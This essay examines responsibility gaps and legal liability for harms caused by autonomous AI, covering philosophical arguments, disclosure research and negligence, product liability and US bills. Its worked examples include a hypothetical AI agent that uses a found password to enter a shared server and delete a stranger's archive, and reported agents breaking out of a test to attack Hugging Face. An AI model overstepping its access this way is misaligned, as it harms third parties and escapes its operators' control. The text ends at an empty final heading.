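Suppose the benefits agency replaces its overnight program with a model that keeps learning from closed cases. The software company tests the model on two years of past claims and tells the agency how often it was wrong. For six months, officials check every suspension the model proposes, and it makes fewer mistakes than they do. The agency then lets it act alone, but limits the number of payments it can stop in one night, audits a sample every month, and runs an appeals office that answers within three days.

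A year later, a supermarket chain changes its pay dates. The first few of its workers whose cases close afterwards happen to have under-declared their wages, so the model begins to treat the new dates as a sign of overpayment. It suspends the payment of one of the chain's workers who declared everything correctly. The appeals office restores her money on the third day, but she loses a flat because the deposit was due the day before.

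### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines make cases like this unavoidable. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considered a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits what would normally count as a war crime. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls Sparrow's version the classic statement of the problem. The two arguments have roughly the same structure:

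1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. No person had both control and foresight over what the machine did.
3. The machine cannot bear blame.
4. So nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Matthias starts with ordinary machines, where responsibility depends on the operating manual. By describing what the machine will do, the manufacturer hands control of it to the operator. Someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their house is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

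A learning machine upsets this arrangement because it changes its own rules during use. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make some errors, so its errors aren't always defects. Matthias imagines a lift that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but cannot predict what the lift will do on a particular morning.

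Having an expert check every machine's decisions is an impractical remedy, because if that many experts were available, nobody would need the machines. Matthias considers this remedy for a program that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, and replies that the program exists because those areas have no expert.

Sparrow considers whether the designers, the commanding officer or the weapon itself could be blamed. The designers built the weapon to make its own choices, so they don't control those choices. The officer sends it into battle but doesn't choose its targets. Holding the officer fully responsible would sometimes mean blaming them for acts they couldn't control. The weapon can't suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is unethical. Matthias thinks that it is unrealistic to give up learning machines, and that morality and law will have to adapt.

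### Did anyone have control?

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich argues that commanders can have control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm because they decide whether to use it, even though they may not choose each target. The head of the benefits agency is in a similar position. They could have kept the model in an advisory role, and they knew that once it acted alone it would wrongly suspend some claimants, though not which ones.

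That is often enough foresight for blame. A driver who speeds past a school can't know which child will step into the road, but deserves blame for hitting one. Matthias dismisses statistical predictions because they don't guarantee that a machine will avoid an error. But the agency's head made a decision about thousands of cases, and an error rate is the right kind of knowledge for that.

Unlike the speeding driver, who took an unreasonable risk, the agency's head chose a system that made fewer mistakes than the officials did, and took precautions against the rest. By Himmelreich's argument, the head must still answer to the claimant for the decision to use the model, but may have done nothing wrong, so the case does have a responsibility gap, though only for blame.

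In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke replies to Sparrow that the military chain of command already solves the problem by distributing responsibility among its members. A benefits agency could do the same by recording who approved the model, who set the nightly limit and who runs the audits. This works less well when the people involved work for different companies and nobody commands them all.

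The argument often doesn't fit actual cases because somebody knew about the problem beforehand. Government lawyers had doubted the legality of Robodebt's method before the scheme began, and Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails about an error before the market opened. If an organisation claims that nobody could have foreseen a harm, investigators should check its records before they accept that there is a gap in responsibility.

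### Can a machine bear blame?

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that moral responsibility is flexible enough to include machines. People can respond to a misbehaving system by correcting it, restricting it or switching it off, much as they respond to a person who does wrong. The agency can retrain its model, but it would do so whether or not anyone considered this blame, and an apology from the model would mean little to the claimant who lost her flat.

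A machine can be a party to a legal case without having a mind. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points to maritime law, under which authorities can arrest a ship. If its owners don't come to court and settle the claim, the court can have the ship sold to pay for the harm. The paper suggests similar treatment for AI agents without an identifiable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could seize the agent's money or stop its software.

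This would compensate victims, but it wouldn't give them anyone to blame. It also suits ownerless agents better than those that belong to a company. If a company could make its agent the only defendant, it could leave the agent with very little money and avoid paying for most of the harm.

### Is a gap in blame always bad?

Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone involved took care. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses an argument by Simpson and Müller that society can accept similar failures from AI. On this view, accidents for which no one is to blame aren't a moral problem if the makers have reduced the total risk, minimised the risk to each person, and kept failures as rare as is technically feasible.

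Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the argument assumes someone can set standards of reasonable care for AI. Engineers have such standards for bridges, but lawyers still disagree about whether they are possible for AI. The objection is especially strong for new AI agents. For its July 2026 test, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute relied on precautions that suited earlier models.

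Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps may be welcome. In a tragic choice, every option wrongs someone, and the person who chooses has to live with it. If two families have equally strong claims to the last emergency flat, an official might reasonably prefer to let a program decide. The supermarket worker's case was different because there was a right answer. She was entitled to her money, and the model got it wrong. Organisations would also have a motive to present ordinary errors as tragic choices.

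In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Königs challenges those who fear responsibility gaps to say exactly when they arise and why they would be so bad, and finds the main worries about their consequences unconvincing. This seems largely right for blame. An organisation can compensate people, and an insurer can raise premiums, without anyone deciding who was at fault. The consequences are more serious when other kinds of responsibility are missing.

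### Four kinds of responsibility that can go missing

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four gaps. The examples from the benefits agency are invented.

| Gap | What is missing | Example at the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone took reasonable care, but the supermarket worker lost her flat |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to others | An official confirms a suspension but can't tell the claimant why the model proposed it |
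| Public accountability | Public bodies that explain their actions to citizens | The supplier keeps its scoring method secret, so the agency can't explain it to parliament |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to fulfil it | The supplier's engineers regard wrong suspensions as the agency's problem, and the agency regards them as a technical matter |

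These gaps can occur separately. In the supermarket case, culpability may be the only gap, because the agency can still trace the error, explain it and correct the model. Robodebt had a smaller gap in culpability, since lawyers had warned about the method, but a large one in public accountability, since the tribunal's decisions against it stayed unpublished. Robodebt also applied fixed rules, which fits Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's view that machine learning is only one cause of these gaps. Long before AI, large organisations had the "problem of many hands", in which many people each contribute a little to a harm.

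Some people may be able to explain an AI system's decision when others can't. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes systems that nobody can understand from systems that particular users can't understand because they lack the skill or time. If its officials lack the skill or time, an agency could give them access to an engineer who can examine the model. But if the supplier retrains the model every few weeks, a new version may replace it before the engineer has finished.

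Public accountability can weaken even when the software is simple. Officials who dealt with claimants in person used to have considerable discretion. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe that much of this discretion has passed to the programmers and data analysts who turn the law into software. A programmer might decide, for example, how far two wage records can differ before the program treats them as a mismatch. That choice affects thousands of claimants who will never meet the programmer. Leslie (2019), in *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety*, a guide for the public sector, warns that being unable to find anyone accountable for a harmful decision may itself violate people's rights.

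Active responsibility can fail in two ways. Some people don't recognise their duty, like a technology manager who believes the job is to make a convenient product and that its effects on privacy are someone else's concern. Others know their duty but can't fulfil it, like soldiers who understand the laws of war but have too little training with a new weapon and face pressure from their superiors to use it. Teaching ethics might help the manager, but the soldiers need training with the weapon and protection if they refuse to use it.

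Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to address all four gaps together through "meaningful human control". Under such control, a system, including the people and organisations around it, responds to the relevant human reasons and abilities. They only outline how to do this.

### When blame falls on the nearest person

People may also blame someone who hardly deserves it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Danaher's warning that people may look for a scapegoat when there is no proper target for blame.

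Elish calls the result a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputations of the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators reasonably assumed it was shut. They made serious mistakes, but the panel had misled them about the state of the reactor.

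The benefits agency could create a moral crumple zone by giving officials one minute to review and sign each suspension. At the rate assumed earlier for hurried officials, they would approve about 80 of every 100 wrong suspensions. If the agency disciplined an official for one of those 80, it would be punishing them for a result that its own staffing had made nearly certain.

Some operators who take the blame are at least partly at fault. The operator of the Uber test car in Tempe was watching television, though Uber had removed several other protections. To judge such cases fairly, an investigator has to find out what the operator could see, how much time they had to react, whether they were free to refuse, and who made those arrangements. Managers who set up a task that few people could do well bear most of the responsibility.

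An organisation can also blame the machine. Eguiluz and colleagues call this "moral outsourcing", in which developers and the institutions that use their systems talk about an AI as if it were responsible. Saying "the algorithm decided" leaves out the people who bought the algorithm, chose its data and let it act without approval.

### Knowledge and control in a supply chain

The supermarket case involved one supplier, but AI products often pass through several companies. Reed and colleagues argue that this separates knowledge of a risk from control over it. The table applies their terms to a benefits system built on a general language model. In those terms, the agency is the "user".

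| Party | What it knows best | What it can change | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer: the company that trains the model | The model's limits and known failures | The model | How others will use the model |
| Deployer: the firm that turns the model into a benefits product | How it adapted the model | The product | Weaknesses that the developer has not disclosed |
| User: the benefits agency | Its claimants, staff and procedures | Whether and how to use the product | Weaknesses found earlier in the chain |
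| Recipient: the claimant | Their own circumstances | Very little, except through an appeal | That a model was involved at all |

Reed and colleagues draw on Fraser and Suzor, who argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. In a supply chain, there may be no party that has both. The firms that adapt a model are often smaller and less technically able than its developer, yet they prepare it for the settings where harm occurs.

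There are three reasons an agency may miss a risk that its suppliers have created. A supplier may know about the risk but keep it confidential, or the supplier may not know about it either. The risk may also come from the way two suppliers' components work together, so that neither supplier could find it alone.

Suppose the developer updates its model to read dates in the American order, with the month first. The firm's product still sends dates with the day first. Each company tests its own part and finds nothing wrong, but the combined system now reads a wage paid on 3 April as one paid on 4 March. The agency sees only that more claimants' records disagree. The claimant knows when she was paid, but not that a model has misread the date.

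Cobbe and colleagues call the result fragmented accountability. Reed and colleagues propose dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. The organisation that uses the system would remain primarily responsible. Microsoft funded their research, but the proposal would give more responsibility to companies that, like Microsoft, supply AI models and cloud services.

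This division is fairer than making the agency answer for faults it couldn't have found. But somebody must work out who contributed what, and the companies with the evidence may prefer to keep it secret. A claimant can't be expected to investigate three organisations over one missing payment. The agency should therefore answer to her first and settle the matter with its suppliers afterwards. To do that, it needs contracts that require suppliers to report model changes and hand over records after an error.

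### How a gap leads to further harm

A responsibility gap is a problem after harm has occurred, and it also makes further harm more likely. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that people who can regularly avoid blame have less reason to strive for safety. A gap can also leave no one responsible for stopping a faulty system, reporting what happened, paying for prevention or learning from the error.

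Stopping a system usually has drawbacks, so whoever does it needs to know in advance that the decision is theirs. Knight Capital's technicians had no clear guidance on this, and its router kept trading. If the benefits agency and its supplier each assume the other is watching the overnight run, neither will stop it until claimants complain.

Reporting fails when the people who see the harm can't explain it and those who could don't see it. An appeals officer may restore 30 payments to supermarket workers in a month and treat each case as a separate mistake. Unless somebody collects these cases and sends them to the engineers, the model will keep making the same error.

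Organisations spend too little on prevention when the losses fall on other people. Suppose a check on pay dates would cost £60,000 a year and save claimants £200,000. Without it, the agency expects to pay £20,000 in compensation and the supplier expects to lose £10,000 in business. Even if they split the cost of the check, they would lose money by buying it, although it would save claimants more than three times what it costs. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic. HMRC, for example, paid very little compensation for its mistaken Child Benefit enquiries.

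An organisation can close these gaps without finding anyone to blame. Before launch, it can name a person with the authority to stop the system, another who collects the errors that appeals and audits find, and a manager whose budget pays for both the safeguards and the harm. In the supermarket case, the second person would notice that many successful appeals came from one employer. The worker who lost her flat would still have nobody to blame, but fewer of her colleagues would lose their payments.

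### What companies tell investors about AI risks

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission must disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. Their filings are public, and misleading statements can have legal consequences. Allmendinger and colleagues checked these filings to see whether companies had disclosed the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused.

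The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to early September 2026, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the risks disclosed in the filings into the same 24 types, such as privacy violations and security weaknesses. For the 1,901 incidents with suitable filings, they could then compare the incident with the company's filings before and after it.

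| When the company disclosed the incident's type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before the incident and at the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before the incident nor at the next filing | 950 | 50.0% |

One of the undisclosed cases happened in December 2018, when a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent and 24 workers went to hospital. Amazon's annual filings before and after the accident mention no harm from AI.

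Companies that only provided an AI system had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 58% of incidents, compared with 38% for companies that both provided and deployed the system and 24% for those that only deployed it. The companies that disclosed the least were those that put AI to use and so decide how much human control to keep. But eight companies account for 87% of all the incidents where the type of risk had been disclosed, so the difference may partly reflect who those companies are. Tesla, for example, had disclosed the type of risk before 93% of its incidents.

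Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings. When a company had already disclosed the risk, its next filing usually left the passage unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

The share of incidents that involved an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. This is weak evidence that companies learn from their own failures, because most began to disclose AI risks at about the same time, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% of the 972 occasions on which a company started to disclose a type of risk came within a year after a similar incident at that company.

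Disclosure also depended on the kind of harm. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as inaccurate outputs and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues think this is probably because harms to society rarely give any one person a claim against the company. That fits the example of the £60,000 check, which nobody buys because the losses fall on others. However, the study measured disclosures, not costs, so some of the undisclosed harms may still have been expensive for the companies.

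The incident databases depend on news coverage and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. The comparison covers only companies registered with the SEC, which excludes OpenAI and every public benefits agency. About three quarters of the 9,001 incidents involved no registered company. The comparison can overstate disclosure, because a vague sentence about flawed algorithms can count. It can also understate it, because it misses incidents that a company reported to a safety regulator or on its website but not in a filing. A missing disclosure does not mean that a company broke the law, since an accident that is terrible for the people involved may be too small to matter to investors.

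The researchers also used the OECD's levels of human involvement to label how much people were involved between the system's act and the harm. Under their rules, the person harmed never counts as the human in the loop, so the agency's program would not count as supervised just because a claimant has two weeks to object to a suspension. The paper gives no breakdown by this label, so its results don't show whether companies disclose less about systems that act without human control.

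## Who is legally liable for the harm?

A court can make a company pay for harm even when nobody deserves moral blame, but the victim needs a legal ground for the claim. The usual grounds are negligence, product liability, responsibility for an agent or employee, and contract. The AI system can't be a defendant, because the law doesn't treat it as a person. The lack of human supervision causes the most difficulty when the victim has to prove that a human was careless or meant to do harm. It matters less when the victim only has to prove that a product was defective or a contract was broken.

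### A stranger's deleted archive

Suppose an accountancy firm tells its AI agent to free up storage space. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old email, logs in to a server that several businesses in the building share, and deletes the archive of a photographer who has never dealt with the firm. No one told the agent to touch the server or was watching when it did. A specialist recovers the photographer's family photographs for €2,000, but her clients' wedding pictures are gone and she has to refund €28,000. The firm bought the agent from a software company, which built it on another company's language model.

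### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the photographer has to show that the firm or one of its suppliers owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss that the law compensates. She could argue that the firm should have kept the agent away from emails containing passwords, or that the software company should have made the agent ask before deleting anything.

The firm would reply that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent did, but courts generally ask whether a reasonable person would have foreseen that kind of harm, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole, and an explosion burned him. Britain's highest court ruled that the people who had left the lamp unattended were responsible, because burns from a lamp were foreseeable even though the explosion was not.

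Reed and colleagues cite Selbst's argument that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can see how the system works. For agents that delete data, this argument is less persuasive now than when Selbst published it in 2020, because a company can hardly call such an accident unforeseeable after PocketOS lost its database in April 2026. The argument is stronger for behaviour that nobody has yet reported.

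Foreseeing a harm doesn't mean having to prevent it at any price. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test that resembles a risk calculation. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent on average:

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm and L the size of the loss. Suppose keeping the agent out of old emails costs the firm €200 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a €30,000 accident from 2% to 0.5%. The precaution prevents an average loss of €450 a year, so skipping it is careless. Removing the last 0.5% would mean paying someone €5,000 a year to watch the agent, to prevent an average loss of only €150 a year. By Hand's test the firm may reasonably decline, and if the accident then happens, the photographer bears the whole €30,000 loss.

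Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises this problem for agents in general. If reasonable care can't remove the risk to third parties, negligence may be the wrong framework. In that case, the photographer's difficulty is that everyone was careful enough, not that the right defendant is hard to find.

She may also struggle to prove that the firm's agent deleted her files, because she doesn't have the firm's logs, which could show it. Recovering the cost of her refunds may be hard too, because courts disagree about whether deleted data counts as damaged property. If it doesn't, the refunds are a purely financial loss, which negligence law often doesn't compensate when the parties are strangers.

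In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Negligence claims in the EU therefore still depend on each country's rules.

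### Product liability

A manufacturer can be liable for a defective product without having been careless. The EU rewrote its law on this in the 2024 Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, and lawyers dispute whether it covers software at all.

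Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A software company therefore can't defend itself just by saying that it never programmed its agent to delete the archive.

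The photographer would still have to prove a defect, and a single harmful act may not show what was wrong with the design. Under the directive, once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. The court must also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction during reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she may need to show only that a defect is likely. The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability by showing that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country has removed that defence.

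Her larger problem is that the directive covers only some types of loss. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damaged property, and destroyed or corrupted data, but not for data used for professional purposes. She could claim the €2,000 for recovering her family photographs, but none of the €28,000 in refunds. Her claim would be against the software company, and perhaps against the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. The accountancy firm only used the product, so the directive doesn't make it liable.

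In Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't say clearly whether software supplied on its own is a product. The Law Commission began reviewing this area of law in 2025.

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law. Many states require claimants alleging a defective design to show that a safer one was feasible. The photographer might be able to show this fairly easily, since a delay before permanent deletion is inexpensive and Railway added one after the PocketOS incident. But American courts haven't settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI go ahead, but the ruling was preliminary and the parties later settled.

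### Responsibility for an agent or employee

If a human employee had deleted the archive while doing the job, the firm would probably have to pay, even if it had trained and supervised that employee perfectly. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. It seems natural to apply it to AI agents, which do work that employees used to do.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents because it makes one party liable for another's legal wrong. An employer becomes vicariously liable only if the employee has, for example, been negligent. An AI agent has no legal duties to breach, so it can't commit a wrong for which someone else could be liable. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers, takes this view of the law of England and Wales in a draft legal statement released for consultation in January 2026. The taskforce also rejects the idea that an AI system could itself be liable,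 and applies the ordinary law of negligence to the people who make and use it. The statement will not bind courts even when it is final, and Reed and colleagues were still citing the draft in July 2026.

The result is similar under American law. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, predicts that courts will ask whether whoever deployed the AI agent authorised its conduct. The accountancy firm authorised the agent to free up storage, but only on the firm's own systems.

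Reed and colleagues point out that people aren't automatically responsible for everything their agents or machines do. Responsibility depends on what a person could foresee and what precautions they took. The photographer therefore faces the same questions here as she did in negligence.

Claimants can still use the law of agency against companies and people. If a firm's employee carelessly gave an AI agent the wrong permissions, the employee committed the wrong and the firm is vicariously liable for it. In a case against Workday, which sells recruitment software, a court allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent when its software screened applicants. The court has not found that Workday discriminated, but the ruling shows how a supplier can become a defendant alongside its customer.

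### Contract

An AI system's autonomy complicates a contract claim less than a claim on any other legal ground. If the software company promised that its agent would never leave the folders it was given, and the agent did, the company has broken its promise even if nobody was careless or could have predicted the breach. The accountancy firm could sue on that promise, but the photographer couldn't, because nobody promised her anything.

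Contracts also determine how much of the compensation each company ends up paying. Suppose the photographer wins €30,000 from the firm, and the firm's contract caps the supplier's liability at one year's fees of €3,000. The firm then bears €27,000, even if the fault lay entirely in the software. The cap doesn't reduce what the photographer can claim. PYMNTS quotes the law firm's warning that contracts between vendors and businesses "do not bind consumers or regulators".

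An agent may make a contract nobody wanted, for example by ordering 400 hard drives instead of four. The United Nations' *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which Reed and colleagues cite, generally makes the user responsible for the order unless the seller knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The model law is binding only in countries that adopt it.

The table brings the photographer's options together.

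| Ground | Whom she could sue | What she has to show | Likely obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The firm, the software company or the model's developer | Carelessness that caused a loss the law compensates | Everyone may have taken reasonable care, or her loss may be purely financial |
| Product liability (new EU directive) | The software company, perhaps the model's developer | A defect that caused the damage | Her clients' pictures are professional data |
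| Agent or employee | The firm | That a person acting for the firm committed a legal wrong | The AI agent can't commit one |
| Contract | Nobody | A promise made to her | She is a stranger |

### Blaming the machine in California

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about refunds for bereaved travellers. The airline argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

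Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 316 has prevented defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law expressly lets them present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people, so it is narrower than PYMNTS suggests in describing it as barring the argument that the AI itself caused the harm.

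If the photographer sued in California, AB 316 would bar the accountancy firm from arguing that the agent had acted on its own. The firm could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, and use the same facts about the agent's unpredictability as evidence. The law doesn't impose liability on anyone who took reasonable care.

### When the law requires intent

If a person had used a found password to enter the server and destroy the archive, prosecutors could charge them under computer crime laws. The main American law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also lets some victims sue. But *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), an article based on Bloomberg's reporting, notes that the Act requires proof of intent. The accountants wanted more disk space, and a court is unlikely to find that they intended the agent to enter the server.

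Intent is easy to show when a company deliberately has its agent access a system. In March 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon accounts. Users had asked the agent to log in for them, but the court found that Amazon had not authorised the access and that the users' permission was not enough. By June the case was before an appeals court, so the rule may change.

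Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". He is right about the photographer's case if everyone took reasonable care, but if somebody was careless, she could still sue that person for negligence, whether or not prosecutors can prove intent.

### The American dispute over liability

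The Trump administration argues that existing liability law works better than new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate". A good argument for this is that a regulator has to guess in advance which precautions will matter, while a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for the cheapest effective ones itself.

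That reason disappears if the company doesn't expect to pay. The administration's argument therefore supports a strong liability law, but its critics dispute whether the United States has one. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, defended the flexibility of existing law at a Senate hearing on 30 September. He thought that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices could support civil claims, but he also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, meaning without proof of carelessness. Chesterman (2026), in *They can book trips and manage work projects*, likewise thinks that the law can handle many of agents' mistakes but that loss of control is harder.

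Members of Congress have proposed three main ways to fill the gap, none of which is law.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the federal hacking law. The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) gives the fullest account of its liability tests in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*. Operators would be liable if they knew their agent would recklessly cause hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that the agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face criminal and civil liability. According to their news release, carried by Targeted News Service, the senators announced the bill on 1 October 2026. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had already introduced it.

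The CLAIM Act, which Democratic representative Lori Trahan released as a draft on 7 October, would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the bill aims to make it easier for third parties to sue.

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The bill was still a discussion draft on 4 December, with one Republican among its three sponsors, and most of its measures would take 18 months to come into effect. The announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), mentions civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models but not the liability clause. The sponsors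 were still asking experts for comments.

The Hawley and Murphy bill would help the photographer only if she could show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable, so a careful developer would still owe her nothing. The drafts of the CLAIM Act and the SAFE AI Act would close that gap. The SAFE AI Act deals with frontier models, the most advanced ones, so it might not cover an agent that runs on a small model, even though such an agent can also delete an entire archive.

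Under strict liability, developers would pay for some accidents that no reasonable precaution could have prevented, and would raise prices or withhold some products. Supporters can reply that this is the purpose, because a company that pays for every accident has to consider whether the agent is worth running at all. In the earlier example, the remaining average loss of €150 a year would become a cost of using the agent, and most firms would pay it. A more serious objection is that a developer can't see or control how thousands of customers set up their agents. It would have to pay for harm caused by an accountancy firm's carelessness with passwords unless the law let it recover the money from the firm.

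Other proposals adapt product liability. The AI LEAD Act, which senators introduced in 2025, would let federal and state attorneys general and private individuals sue over defective AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Claimants could rely on circumstantial evidence if a defect usually causes the kind of harm they suffered, as Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a model state law that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model.

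The RISE Act, also from 2025, would go in the opposite direction. According to VentureBeat's *Senators RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, it would protect developers from lawsuits if they publish how their systems work and fail. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or took more than 30 days to update the documents after finding a flaw. Professionals such as doctors would stay liable to their clients for how they used the system.

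### The Tesla verdict and the OpenAI lawsuit

In April 2019 a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car ran through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame, partly because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

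On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found that Tesla had sold a car with a defective design and had failed to warn users adequately. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla had said it would appeal.

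The jury's findings show that a human supervisor's obvious failure doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer from liability. They don't establish a general rule, because a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts. Autopilot also required the driver to watch the road, so the case offers little direct guidance on systems that nobody supervises. A manufacturer would probably find it harder to share the blame if there were no driver.

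California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July attack on Hugging Face by the company's agents. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the allegations. If a court accepts that developers should have expected agents to break out of a test, later victims will find it easier to prove carelessness. A win for California might not compensate Hugging Face, though, because the state brought the lawsuit, not the company.

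### Logs and permissions

Whoever holds the records has a large advantage in these cases. In the Florida lawsuit, Tesla said it did not have key data from the crash, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. The photographer has no such computer to examine, so if the accountancy firm kept no record of what its agent did, she may never learn who deleted her archive.

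The firm and the software company should therefore both keep logs, with a copy where the agent can't alter or delete it. The AI Act requires logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but that may be too short, because victims generally have three years to claim under the Product Liability Directive, counted from when they knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. Storing every log for that long would be expensive and could conflict with privacy law. A reasonable compromise is to keep records of deletions, payments and access to outside systems for the full period, and discard the rest sooner.

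A named party should also be responsible for the agent's permissions. The deployer is usually best placed to record who gave the agent each power, when and why. If the accountancy firm's record shows that nobody granted access to the shared server, the firm has evidence that it set sensible limits. The photographer has evidence of carelessness if the record shows that a manager gave the agent every password to save time.

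The risk analysis may become evidence. Suppose the firm's analysis listed access to old emails as a danger and priced the remedy at €200, but nobody acted on it. The photographer's lawyer would then have strong evidence that the firm knew about the danger and how little it would cost to fix. A firm that never looked for an obvious danger has also failed to take reasonable care, even if its managers thought it safer not to write such things down.

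### Insurance, and victims who stay unpaid

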